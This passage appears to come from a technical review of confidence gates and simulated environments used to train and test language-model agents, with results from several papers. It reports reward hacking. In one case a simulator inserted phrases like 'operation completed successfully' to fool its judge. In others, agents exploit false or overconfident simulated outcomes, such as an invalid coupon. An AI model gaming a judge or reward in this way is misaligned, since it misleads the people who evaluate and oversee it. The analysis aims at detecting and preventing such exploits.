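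Zhang and colleagues set a threshold for each combination of game, agent and language model, using recorded games in which they could compare confidence with accuracy. The thresholds are high, from 0.999 to 0.999999, because the simulator gave nearly all its predictions high confidence. In ALFWorld, its average confidence was 0.991, while the average word overlap with the real text (F1) was 0.76. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 0.977 and 0.61. A penalty equal to one minus the confidence would need a weight of about 27 in ALFWorld and 17 in ScienceWorld to match the average shortfall in word overlap.

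The confidence signal ranked predictions better than chance. When two predictions differed in quality, the better one had the higher confidence 66% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

These thresholds can't carry over to web pages, because their strictness depends on length. Suppose a prediction has 40 tokens, one of them uncertain and the others fully certain. To pass a threshold of 0.99999, the uncertain token needs a probability of at least 0.9996. On a page of 4,000 tokens, it needs only 0.961, so the overconfident coupon prediction, at 0.97, would pass. If the copied tokens have probabilities of 0.999 instead of 1, the page fails even when the model is certain of the outcome.

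The gate raised task success slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested two agent designs on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks, with five attempts per task. The table converts their success rates into tasks solved, out of 448 for each language model.

| Language model | No simulator | Simulator, no gate | Simulator with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 145 | 152 | 164 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 246 | 230 | 245 |

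Ungated predictions hurt GPT-5.4-mini's performance, and the gate removed nearly all of that harm but added no benefit. The gated agent solved two and three more tasks than the agent with no simulator in two of the four settings, and two and four fewer in the other two. Gemma, the weaker model, did better with the simulator and better still with the gate. The largest difference came on the first attempt at ScienceWorld tasks, where one Gemma agent succeeded on 37% with the gated simulator, 24% with the ungated one and 29% with no simulator.

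Success was higher with the gate than without it in all eight settings, by 2.9 percentage points on average. In three settings, the gain was a single task. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. For the Gemma agent with the largest gain over five attempts, they run from 42% to 62% with the gate and from 37% to 57% without it. The effect could still be real, because both versions attempted the same tasks and a paired comparison would be more sensitive. Gains in all eight settings would be unlikely by chance if the settings were independent, but they share tasks and models.

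The experiments also have no control that hides the same share of predictions at random, so it is unclear whether the gate helped by hiding wrong predictions or by hiding some predictions regardless of accuracy. The share was probably small. In ALFWorld, 134 tasks with five attempts each and a limit of 30 steps per attempt allow at most 20,100 steps. One Gemma agent saw predictions on 17,867 steps, so the gate hid no more than 11% of its predictions. Across the four Gemma settings, the agents changed their draft action on only 5% to 17% of the steps on which they saw a prediction.

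Prediction accuracy had little effect on success in these games. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the simulator's memory before each recorded ScienceWorld game, the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 52% to 21%. But clearing it before each task lowered the ungated agents' success by only about one point. A look-ahead agent can often recover from a wrong prediction, and the simulator could also rebuild some memory over the five attempts.

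Some of the simulator's errors resembled the expired coupon example. In one ALFWorld game, the simulator predicted that the agent would pick up a soap bottle from a bin because its prompt contained an earlier successful pickup, but the game returned "Nothing happens." An agent training in the simulator would continue as if it had the bottle.

### Choosing which programs to run

MLE-World uses confidence to decide when to replace a prediction with a real result. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on about 497,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs written by AI agents. The model reads a program and a description of the data, then predicts the type of error (if any), the terminal output and the validation score. On 1,700 new programs from the same 17 tasks, it got the error type right 86% of the time, and a judge model accepted its predicted terminal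 output 78% of the time.

The confidence score is the probability of the most likely of 82 error labels, one of which means that the program runs without an error. Because all three predictions were more often right at higher confidence, Ko and colleagues examined what would happen if the agent skipped the real run whenever confidence reached a threshold. They counted a skip as wrong if the run would have succeeded and the predicted score was off by more than 5%, or if the run would have failed and the prediction gave the wrong error type or cause.

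| Predicted outcome | Confidence needed to skip | Wrong among skipped | Run time skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 15.5% | 67.7% |
| Success | 0.50 | 17.8% | 99.6% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 15.0% | 55.9% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 19.9% | 87.7% |

Even when the gate requires a confidence of 0.90, 15.5% of the skipped successes are wrong. The label means only that the program will run without an error, so its probability doesn't directly measure whether the predicted score is right.

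Ko and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.50 for predicted successes. This skips 99.6% of the time needed to run those programs, so the gate accepts almost every predicted success without running the program. For predicted failures they chose 0.56 or 0.83, depending on the search method. Programs that fail usually crash within seconds, so running them to get the exact error message takes little time.

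Two further rules override confidence. The agent always runs a program whose predicted score is the best so far, and never runs one that the simulator predicts will time out. The first rule guards against over-optimistic predictions, because a program has to run before it can become the final submission. The second means that the agent can't correct a false timeout prediction, because it never runs the program. The simulator is worst at predicting timeouts, and labeled only 62% of actual timeouts correctly.

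With a budget of 12 hours per attempt, the gate cut real execution time by 30% to 40% across five search methods, from 7.8–8.9 hours to 4.8–6.2 hours. It did not visibly reduce quality. The submissions' average percentile on human leaderboards rose for four methods and fell for one, with changes ranging from −0.9 to +4.7 points. Only the largest change, which had a standard error of 1.3, was clearly bigger than the noise.

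The best thresholds were hard to identify. In a three-hour trial with one random seed, the method that revises a program step by step reached an average percentile of 32 without a gate. With three different pairs of thresholds, it reached 37, 21 and 47. Part of this spread is probably luck, so the pair that scores best in a few such trials may have done so by chance.

Ko and colleagues also compared the confidence gate with a random gate, which ran programs with 50% probability wherever the fixed rules left a choice. After eight hours, the average percentile was 47.2 with the confidence gate and 47.4 with the random gate, and the difference had a standard error of 2.3. The confidence gate used 4.5 hours of real execution, 19% less than the random gate's 5.5 hours. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that it matters which runs the gate skips.

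The two gates used different amounts of execution time, which weakens the comparison. A random gate with a probability below 50% would also have saved time, possibly without lowering quality. A gate that skipped every predicted success and ran every predicted failure might do equally well without using confidence. To isolate the value of confidence, the random gate would have to skip the same shares of predicted successes and predicted failures as the confidence gate.

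In one of the search methods, the agent adds a bonus to the predicted scores of uncertain programs, in case the simulator's predictions are too low. When the agent applied the bonus while improving working programs, the average percentile was 45.4, compared with 38.6 without it. The standard errors were 2.4 and 3.5, so the gain is in doubt. The bonus makes sense only because the uncertain program can then be tested in a real run.

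Accuracy was also lower on three tasks that Ko and colleagues left out of training. The judge accepted 53% of terminal outputs, down from 78%, and the error type was right 60% of the time, down from 86%. They didn't test the gate on these tasks, so it is unknown whether confidence fell along with accuracy. The same question applies to a web simulator used on a shop that wasn't in its training data.

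### Accepting revised tool calls

In Dual-Frontier, Zhu and colleagues applied gates to tool calls, in which an agent names a function and fills in its arguments. The agent, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, writes a call in response to a request from one of three public benchmarks. The simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, then proposes a revised call and predicts its consequences, and a gate determines whether the revision replaces the original.

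The table gives each gate's coverage and selective risk, averaged over the benchmarks. Selective risk here is an average loss between 0 and 1 relative to the agent's original call, written as a percentage, so it can differ from the share of revisions that were wrong.

| Gate | Llama: coverage | Llama: risk | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 79% | 100% | 86% |
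| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 99.3% | 72% | 99.6% | 82% |
| Agreement of at least 3/7 | 83% | 68% | 80% | 78% |
| Low predicted risk | 83% | 71% | 82% | 82% |
| Calibrated margin | 58% | 28% | 58% | 18% |

The calibrated margin combines uncertainty with predicted benefit. The simulator scores the revision against the original call several times, and S is the average predicted advantage. The gate accepts the revision if

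S − B − ξ > 0,

where B allows for the simulator's error and ξ for the limited number of scores. Zhu and colleagues compute B from confidence, agreement and predicted risk, then correct it by conformal calibration on 20% of the requests. For L scores and a failure probability δ,

ξ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/L).

With ten scores and δ = 10%, ξ is 0.68, while the advantage can't exceed 1. Reducing ξ to 0.2 takes 115 scores for a single revision, and doing that for every page of a simulated rollout would take a great deal of compute.

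The table doesn't show that confidence or agreement is a poor signal. The confidence threshold of 0.70 rejected almost nothing because nearly every revision scored at least that high. Zhu and colleagues fixed the thresholds for the single-signal gates in advance but fitted the margin on labeled examples, and the margin gate accepted far fewer revisions. A fair comparison would calibrate every gate on the same 20% of requests and raise the confidence and agreement thresholds until those gates also accepted 58% of revisions.

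Predicted benefit accounts for much of the reported advantage. A gate that ignored uncertainty and accepted any revision with a positive S had average task success rates of 84.6% with Llama and 85.8% with Qwen, compared with 80.1% and 81.0% for the agreement gate. Adding both uncertainty terms to predicted benefit raised success to 91.6% and 92.0%.

However, the published figures can't all be right if, as Zhu and colleagues say, every gate chose among the same revisions. On BFCL v4, the function-calling benchmark, accepting every revision gave Llama a success rate of 22.5%. The confidence gate accepted 99.5% of revisions, so its success rate could differ from that by at most half a point, but the reported rate is 35.1%. The margin's figures have the same problem. The risk over all revisions was 93%, and the margin accepted 56% of them. Even if every rejected revision had the maximum loss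 of 1, the risk among the accepted ones would be about 88%, but the reported risk is 9%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the benchmark results are weak evidence for any ranking of the gates.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the principle in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, where they could compute the true value of every decision. The simulator was a table of transition probabilities estimated from samples. Accepting every change with a positive predicted benefit led to harmful choices in 5.1% of cases. Requiring the predicted benefit to exceed the possible error cut this to 0.3%, across 11,520 proposed changes. A low harm rate alone doesn't show that a gate is useful, because a gate that rejects every change would have a harm rate of zero, but Zhu and colleagues report that the total gain stayed positive.

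In a further test, the simulator guided repeated updates to a policy, with the same number of real transitions for each method. Without a gate, 44 updates were harmful. A gate with evenly spread data collection reduced this to 10, and collecting data where a decision depended on it reduced it to 4. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training a policy through a gate. With little real data, however, the version of the gate that carries a guarantee can reject every change. Targeted collection also didn't perform best in every setting.

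### Agents that misuse accurate predictions

Even a perfect gate might not improve an agent that handles predictions badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a simulator that was an exact copy of the environment, where they could try an action before taking it for real. The tasks were a grid with holes to avoid, indoor navigation, robot manipulation and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

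Access to the copy lowered average success rates for six models, left one unchanged and raised two slightly. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its rate rose from 47% to 48%. GPT-5's clearest gain, from 77% to 89%, was on the grid with holes, where a wrong step ends the game and a trial step is most useful. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use simulation better.

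When Qian and colleagues made the agents simulate before every action, average success dropped further in all four kinds of task. They had GPT-4o sort the cases where simulation did harm. Common causes were repeating the same actions, planning again and again without acting, and misreading the simulated result. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing alternatives. Attempts with more simulator calls failed more often, though hard tasks may prompt more calls.

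The step limit may explain part of the harm. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated action uses one of the agent's steps, just as a real one does, so an agent that must simulate every action first has only half its steps left for real ones. Simulation could therefore lower success even when its predictions are accurate.

Other experiments show that language models can use predictions when they receive them in a suitable form. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent's actions matched a teacher's more often when it received perfect predictions and less often when it received noisy ones. Ko and colleagues had a model combine four candidate programs into a new one. The new program reached an average percentile of 14.0 when the model saw only the code, 20.6 when it also saw the simulator's predicted outputs and 20.4 when it saw the real outputs. The model received the four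 outcomes together and didn't have to decide when to simulate.

These findings make gating results for look-ahead agents harder to interpret. If an agent succeeds more often when a gate hides predictions, the predictions may have been wrong, or the agent may have used correct ones badly. Training inside a simulator removes this ambiguity, because the agent treats the simulated page as its current page and can't ignore it.

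### Longer rollouts and policies that train against the gate

None of these experiments tested its gate on web pages. WorldEvolver's simulator writes short game messages, and MLE-World chooses from a fixed list of error types that appeared in its training logs. A shop's pages have no such labels, and much of the state that determines the next page is stored on a server. MLE-World receives the complete program, which is closer to giving a web simulator the site's source code than to showing it a shopping cart page.

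The gates also score each prediction separately. MLE-World's agent can revise a program several times using only predicted outputs, but the gate doesn't lower an output's confidence score when an earlier output was doubtful. If each predicted page had the 17.8% error rate of MLE-World's skipped successes and the errors were independent, only 14% of ten-page web rollouts would be free of errors.

Rejecting a prediction does little harm in these experiments because the agent has a fallback. WorldEvolver's agent acts without a prediction, MLE-World's runs the program, and Dual-Frontier's keeps its original call. A simulated web rollout, however, can't continue without a next page, so when the predicted page is doubtful, the designer has to end the rollout, fetch the page from a real site, or let the agent continue on the doubtful page at a lower reward. None of these experiments tested the last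 option, which is an uncertainty penalty.

Most importantly, none of the language-model agents was trained against its gate. Even without training, search favors candidates that the simulator overrates. Suppose 2% of candidate programs trigger a confident error that makes them look excellent. An agent that picks the best-looking of four candidates will pick such a program about 8% of the time, and with 100 candidates it will do so 87% of the time. Ko and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that the programs they used to propose thresholds don't fully reflect the confidence values that arise during search. But their agent then runs the chosen program, which exposes the error. Reinforcement learning on simulated pages searches over far more than 100 attempts, and the agent keeps the reward for a confident error unless the designer adds checks against real pages.

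## Observations from agents trained or tested on simulated environments

The confidence gates tested so far handled games, programs and tool calls. DynaWeb, WebEvolver, WebSynthesis, WebWorld and Qwen-AgentWorld train agents on simulated web pages and describe how often the pages were wrong. They limit the effect of these errors mainly through short rollouts, real data and judge models. None of the five describes an uncertainty penalty or a rule that ends a rollout when the simulator is uncertain, although other web systems may use one.

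### DynaWeb's simulator and training method

Ding and colleagues built DynaWeb's simulator from GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and recorded sessions in the NNetNav dataset. They showed the unmodified model pairs of successive real pages and had it describe each change and write out its reasoning. They then fine-tuned the simulator to produce the same reasoning and description from only the first page and the action.

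During agent training, the simulator also has to apply its description to the old page to produce the new one, and Ding and colleagues did not train it for this step. It may correctly predict that a coupon fails and still write the wrong total into the new page. A confidence score computed only on the description would miss that error.

The agent is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to imitate NNetNav sessions. Each simulated rollout starts from a random page in those sessions, often in the middle of a task. It ends after five steps, or earlier if the simulator produces a final page. Ding and colleagues chose this limit to reduce the effect of hallucinated pages. Starting partway through a task can let the agent finish within five steps even if the whole task takes ten.

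After a language model has judged whether the rollout completed the task, the agent learns through Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). As in GRPO, each rollout gets an advantage A_i by comparison with the rest of its group. GSPO then measures how much an update has changed the probability of the whole rollout. If y_i is all the text that the agent wrote and |y_i| its number of tokens, the ratio is

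s_i = [π_new(y_i) / π_old(y_i)]^(1/|y_i|),

and training maximizes the group's average of

min(s_i A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i).

Clipping removes the incentive to make a rewarded rollout more likely once s_i exceeds 1 + ε. Every token in the rollout shares the same ratio and advantage, so a reward earned on a false coupon page reinforces all the agent's actions equally.

Ding and colleagues also replace half of the simulated rollouts, chosen at random, with real expert trajectories from NNetNav. This weakens the reward for a false success without removing it. Suppose two of eight simulated rollouts succeed by using the coupon and the rest fail. Under GRPO's normalization, each coupon rollout has an advantage of 1.73. If four of the eight are instead expert trajectories with a reward of 1, and only one of the other four succeeds, by using the coupon, its advantage is 0.77. If all four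 simulated rollouts succeed by using the coupon, every reward in the group is 1, so the update does not discourage using it.

### What DynaWeb's results show about simulator error

DynaWeb's agent succeeded on 31.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 15.8% for the agent it started from and 26.7% for WebRL, which learned from real interaction. These differences can't be attributed to simulated pages alone, because the agents also differ in training method and data.

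In one comparison that isolates the simulator's effect, Ding and colleagues replaced their simulator with the unmodified GPT-oss-120b and kept everything else the same. Success fell from 31.0% to 20.9% on WebArena and from 35.4% to 28.6% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live sites. The agent trained with the unmodified model may have exploited the simulator's errors or learned less from noisy pages. Tracking simulated and real success during training would help distinguish these explanations, since exploitation makes simulated success rise while real success stalls or falls.

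Agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than the imitation-trained baseline. Agents trained with about 40% real trajectories did much better, and adding more real data helped little. Ding and colleagues conclude that real data correct the simulator's biases. But the expert trajectories also show the agent correct solutions, so part of the gain might appear even with a perfect simulator.

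Success was highest when simulated rollouts averaged four or five steps. Ding and colleagues attribute the decline with longer rollouts to accumulated errors. Longer rollouts also spread a single reward over more actions, which makes learning harder on real pages too. Only the same test on a real site could show how much of the decline comes from the simulator.

The measured error rates make their explanation plausible. When an action changed only part of the page, the predicted change matched the real one 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a completely different page, and GPT-5, as judge, rated 12% of those predictions as completely wrong. These figures imply that about 6% of all predictions are bad. If errors are independent, 72% of five-page rollouts contain no bad page, compared with just over half of ten-page rollouts. The figures come from a fixed evaluation set, so error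 rates may be higher on the pages that an agent seeks out during training.

### How the other systems limit errors

| System | How the agent learns | Length of simulated rollouts | Main protection against errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaWeb | Reinforcement learning | Up to 5 steps | Real expert trajectories |
| WebEvolver | Imitation | Up to 7 steps | Judge model, real successes |
| WebSynthesis | Imitation | Set by a search budget | Value threshold, page cache |
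| WebWorld | Imitation | Simulator handles 30 or more steps | Keeping only successful rollouts |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Reinforcement learning | Up to 50 turns in one experiment | Detailed starting state and instructions |

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B as both agent and simulator, using sessions the agent had recorded on live sites. They then simulated the tasks the agent had failed on those sites. The original Llama model judged these rollouts, and they trained the agent to imitate the accepted ones along with its successes on live sites.

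They argue that hallucinated pages are not a critical problem in training, because the agent has to learn which actions to take, not how to predict pages. But the pages got worse quickly. GPT-4o's overall quality rating fell from 73% for the first predicted page to 52% for the second and 45% for the third.

The argument holds for some errors but not others. An invented headline does little harm and may add useful variety, as Fang and colleagues suggest, but an invented discount teaches the agent a false solution. Choosing tasks that the agent has failed makes false solutions more likely. Suppose the simulator turns 10% of failed attempts into apparent successes. If the agent can solve 60% of the tasks, 6% of the apparent successes are false. If it can solve only 10%, the share is 47%.

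The simulated rollouts still raised success on 473 WebVoyager tasks from 38.7% to 42.5%, or by about 18 tasks. Synthetic trajectories that Fang and colleagues generated without a world model raised it only to 39.0%, so the simulator seems to have contributed more than extra training text.

Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *WebSynthesis*, used the simulator to search a tree of possible actions. At each point, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

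U = v + c√(ln n_parent / n_branch).

Here v is the branch's average value according to GPT-4, n_parent and n_branch are visit counts, and c sets the strength of the second term. That term resembles an uncertainty estimate, but it raises the score of a rarely visited branch, whereas a penalty would lower it. It also measures only how little the search has explored a branch, not whether the simulated page is right.

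The agent then imitated about 4,000 simulated trajectories, including both paths that passed a value threshold and paths in which the agent backed out of a mistake. Gao and colleagues report a success rate of 14.9% on a subset of WebArena, compared with 11.2% for an agent trained on 7,400 real trajectories. But only their own agent had first practised describing pages and predicting changes. The agent trained on real trajectories also reached 14.9% when given the same practice, and the agent trained on simulated ones reached 9.7% without it. The percentages fit a test of 134 tasks, so the 1.5-point lead for real trajectories without practice is only two tasks.

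WebSynthesis also stores each simulated page under its web address and shows the same page when the agent returns, so reloading a page doesn't generate a new outcome. However, the stored page can be out of date if an action changes the site's state but not the address. For example, if the cart keeps its address after the agent applies a valid coupon, the stored page will still show the old total.

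*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained its simulators on more than a million recorded trajectories. Imitating 8,000 successful simulated trajectories raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's WebArena score from 9.8% to 20.7% and a 14-billion-parameter agent's from 15.1% to 24.3%. The paper has no matching agent trained on 8,000 real trajectories, so the gains don't show how much simulator errors reduced the agents' performance.

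Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to generate overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action, an error that an agent can exploit. Their data cleaning may contribute. They removed transitions in which an action had no visible effect, because slow loading often causes these, and for one part of the data they kept only successful attempts. The first filter would also remove real failures, such as a shop silently ignoring an expired coupon. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a similar filter for its web, desktop and phone data. Neither paper tests whether this filter makes the simulator more optimistic.

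In one look-ahead experiment, WebWorld uses the agent's uncertainty about its action, not the simulator's uncertainty about its predictions. A hybrid search that ran the simulator only when the agent was unsure scored 65.5 on MiniWob++, a set of small browser tasks, the same as ordinary look-ahead with the same models.

### Training on simulated tools and search engines

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports reinforcement learning mostly on tool use, web search and personal-computer tasks, so its results apply only indirectly to agents that click through pages. The agent trains with a simulator that predicts the result of each tool call, and is then tested in a real environment.

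Training in a simulator without task-specific instructions did not help on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 applications, where success went from 32.4% to 31.5%. Success rose to 36.1% when the researchers gave the simulator instructions for each task, which specified the errors and partial results to return and the final state that counted as success. On MCPMark, another tool benchmark, success was 21.5% before training, 24.6% after training in the simulator without these instructions, and 33.8% after training in the simulator with them.

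The instructions gave the simulator more information and also made the tasks harder, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The result does fit the paper's view that a missing initial state is the main bottleneck. For the coupon, supplying that state means telling the simulator the expiry date instead of estimating its uncertainty about the date. A designer can do this for an invented shop but usually not for a real one, because the designer can't read the real shop's database.

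In the search experiment, the agent adapted closely to its simulator. The researchers built fictional worlds, each around a database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, and had the simulator leave the full answer out of its search results. Over training, the number of pages the agent opened to read in full rose from about 2.5 to 4.0 per task. For an agent trained on a live search engine, it fell from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. The simulator-trained agent scored 50.3% on a real search benchmark, compared with 45.6% for the agent trained on live search. Reading more pages was a useful habit here, but an agent can also learn harmful habits from a simulator's unrealistic behaviour.

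The simulator also learned to exploit a judge. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve its predictions, it began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its scores. To counter this, they based a tenth of the reward on fixed rules and had the judge check predictable content for exact matches. In web training, a simulator that inserts such phrases could also mislead the judge that scores the agent.

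### Simulated success and success on replay

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, measured directly how much simulated success carries over. They fine-tuned language models as simulators of text environments, had agents complete tasks in them, and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

CR = success on replay / success when acting in the real environment.

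The table gives results for a simulator built from Qwen2.5-7B. The averages cover seven agents.

| Environment and agent | Real | Simulated | Replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, average | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| TextWorld, average | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini | 97.4% | 100% | 69.4% | 0.71 |
| WebShop, average | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |
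| WebShop, GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.16 |

GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the simulator, but 31% of its action sequences failed in the game engine. The same agent succeeded on 97.4% of tasks when it played the real game, so the tasks weren't too hard for it. The sequences failed because the simulator had accepted actions that the game would not.

The low average ratio for WebShop has a different cause. Agents succeeded on 21.8% of tasks in the simulator, compared with 30.2% in the real shop, and most of the simulated successes still worked when replayed. The simulator mainly made the tasks too hard, which Li and colleagues attribute to the variety of search results. An uncertainty penalty would not help, because it would lower the reward of rollouts that already score too low.

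To find false successes, a designer should compare replay success with simulated success instead of real success, though the difference is only a lower bound. If 50% of rollouts succeed in simulation and 45% succeed on replay, at least 5% of rollouts are false successes, and the share is higher if some rollouts that failed in simulation succeed on replay. Recording both outcomes for every rollout gives the exact count. None of these agents had trained against the simulator, so the figures also exclude errors that an agent would learn to seek out during training.

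*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long predictions. Three language models picked the real next page from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time. When they wrote a complete plan for a computer task, 50% to 65% of the plans matched the procedure in a tutorial. The paper concludes that the models' knowledge of an environment breaks down over long horizons. However, the two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% on the first task and almost nothing on the second, so the gap doesn't measure how fast errors accumulate.

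### A predictable simulator can still be wrong

LOGIGEN trains agents with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user ran at a low temperature, the agent earned a higher reward in training, but its real competence was worse. A simulated user that answers in nearly the same way every time is easier to exploit, because the agent can learn whatever works on that one user.

The same thing can happen with web pages. The simulator that gives the discount a probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.80 nats at that step. If a successful purchase earns 1 and λ is 1, the average reward for clicking "Apply" after the penalty is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. At a temperature of 0.5, the discount appears in 91% of samples and the entropy falls, so the average rises to about 0.55. Near zero temperature, the discount always appears, the entropy is zero and the reward is 1. Lowering the temperature therefore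 removes the penalty and makes the exploit more reliable without adding any information about the coupon.

Low entropy in the sampled pages can reflect the sampling settings instead of knowledge. Computing the entropy from the original probabilities would avoid this problem but would not help with confident errors.

### Comparing the substitutes for a penalty

Short rollouts limit accumulated errors and need no uncertainty estimate. They don't protect against a single false page, since an agent that starts at the cart can apply the coupon and check out within five steps. They can also prevent the agent from practising long tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that long tasks are one reason DynaWeb did worse than the strongest competing agents on some sites, including GitHub.

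Adding real information to the rollout can correct the facts that later pages depend on. When Li and colleagues started WebShop rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This works well in a shop where most simulation errors come from the search results. A real cart page would not be enough for the coupon, because the outcome appears only after the agent clicks "Apply".

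Broader training data can also make a simulator more robust to a changing agent. In the preprint of the same work, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a simulator trained on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 from each of four agents. In a science game, GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the second, although neither training set included that agent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though Claude was one of the four. When the amount of data is fixed, including more kinds of behaviour may make the simulator less accurate for some agents.

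Retrieval supplies missing knowledge from documents. When Mei and colleagues gave their three models relevant tutorials, the share of plans that matched the reference procedure rose to between 85% and 95%. The reference procedures also came from tutorials, which makes a large gain easier. In tests with computer-use agents, their full method improved success by 5.6% to 23.4% relative to the baselines. A help page retrieved for the simulator could show that a shop takes payment before the address, or when a public coupon expires, but not whether a particular customer has already used the coupon.

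A judge model can discard rollouts that contradict themselves or fail the task, but it works from the same simulated pages as the agent. If the coupon page looks normal, the judge will accept it. Allowing more checks can also lower the success rate. In the preprint, Li and colleagues had WebShop agents simulate the result before checking out and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 it was 25.6%. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks change the agent's context and behaviour. More checks also give the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase. GPT-4o, however, did best with up to 50 checks.

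Replay on real sites can expose a confident error that every other check misses, because the real site determines the outcome. However, it is the slowest check. A replay can also fail for harmless reasons, such as a changed button identifier, so a person or program has to find out why it failed.

A designer can estimate the share of false successes by replaying a random sample of rollouts on the real site. Suppose the judge accepts 8,000 simulated trajectories, as many as the agents trained with WebWorld imitated. If the designer replays a random 100 and 30 fail because the real site responds differently, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The designer could use uncertainty estimates to choose further replays on doubtful pages, but has to keep the random sample separate, because only the random sample can find errors on pages where the estimated uncertainty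 is low.
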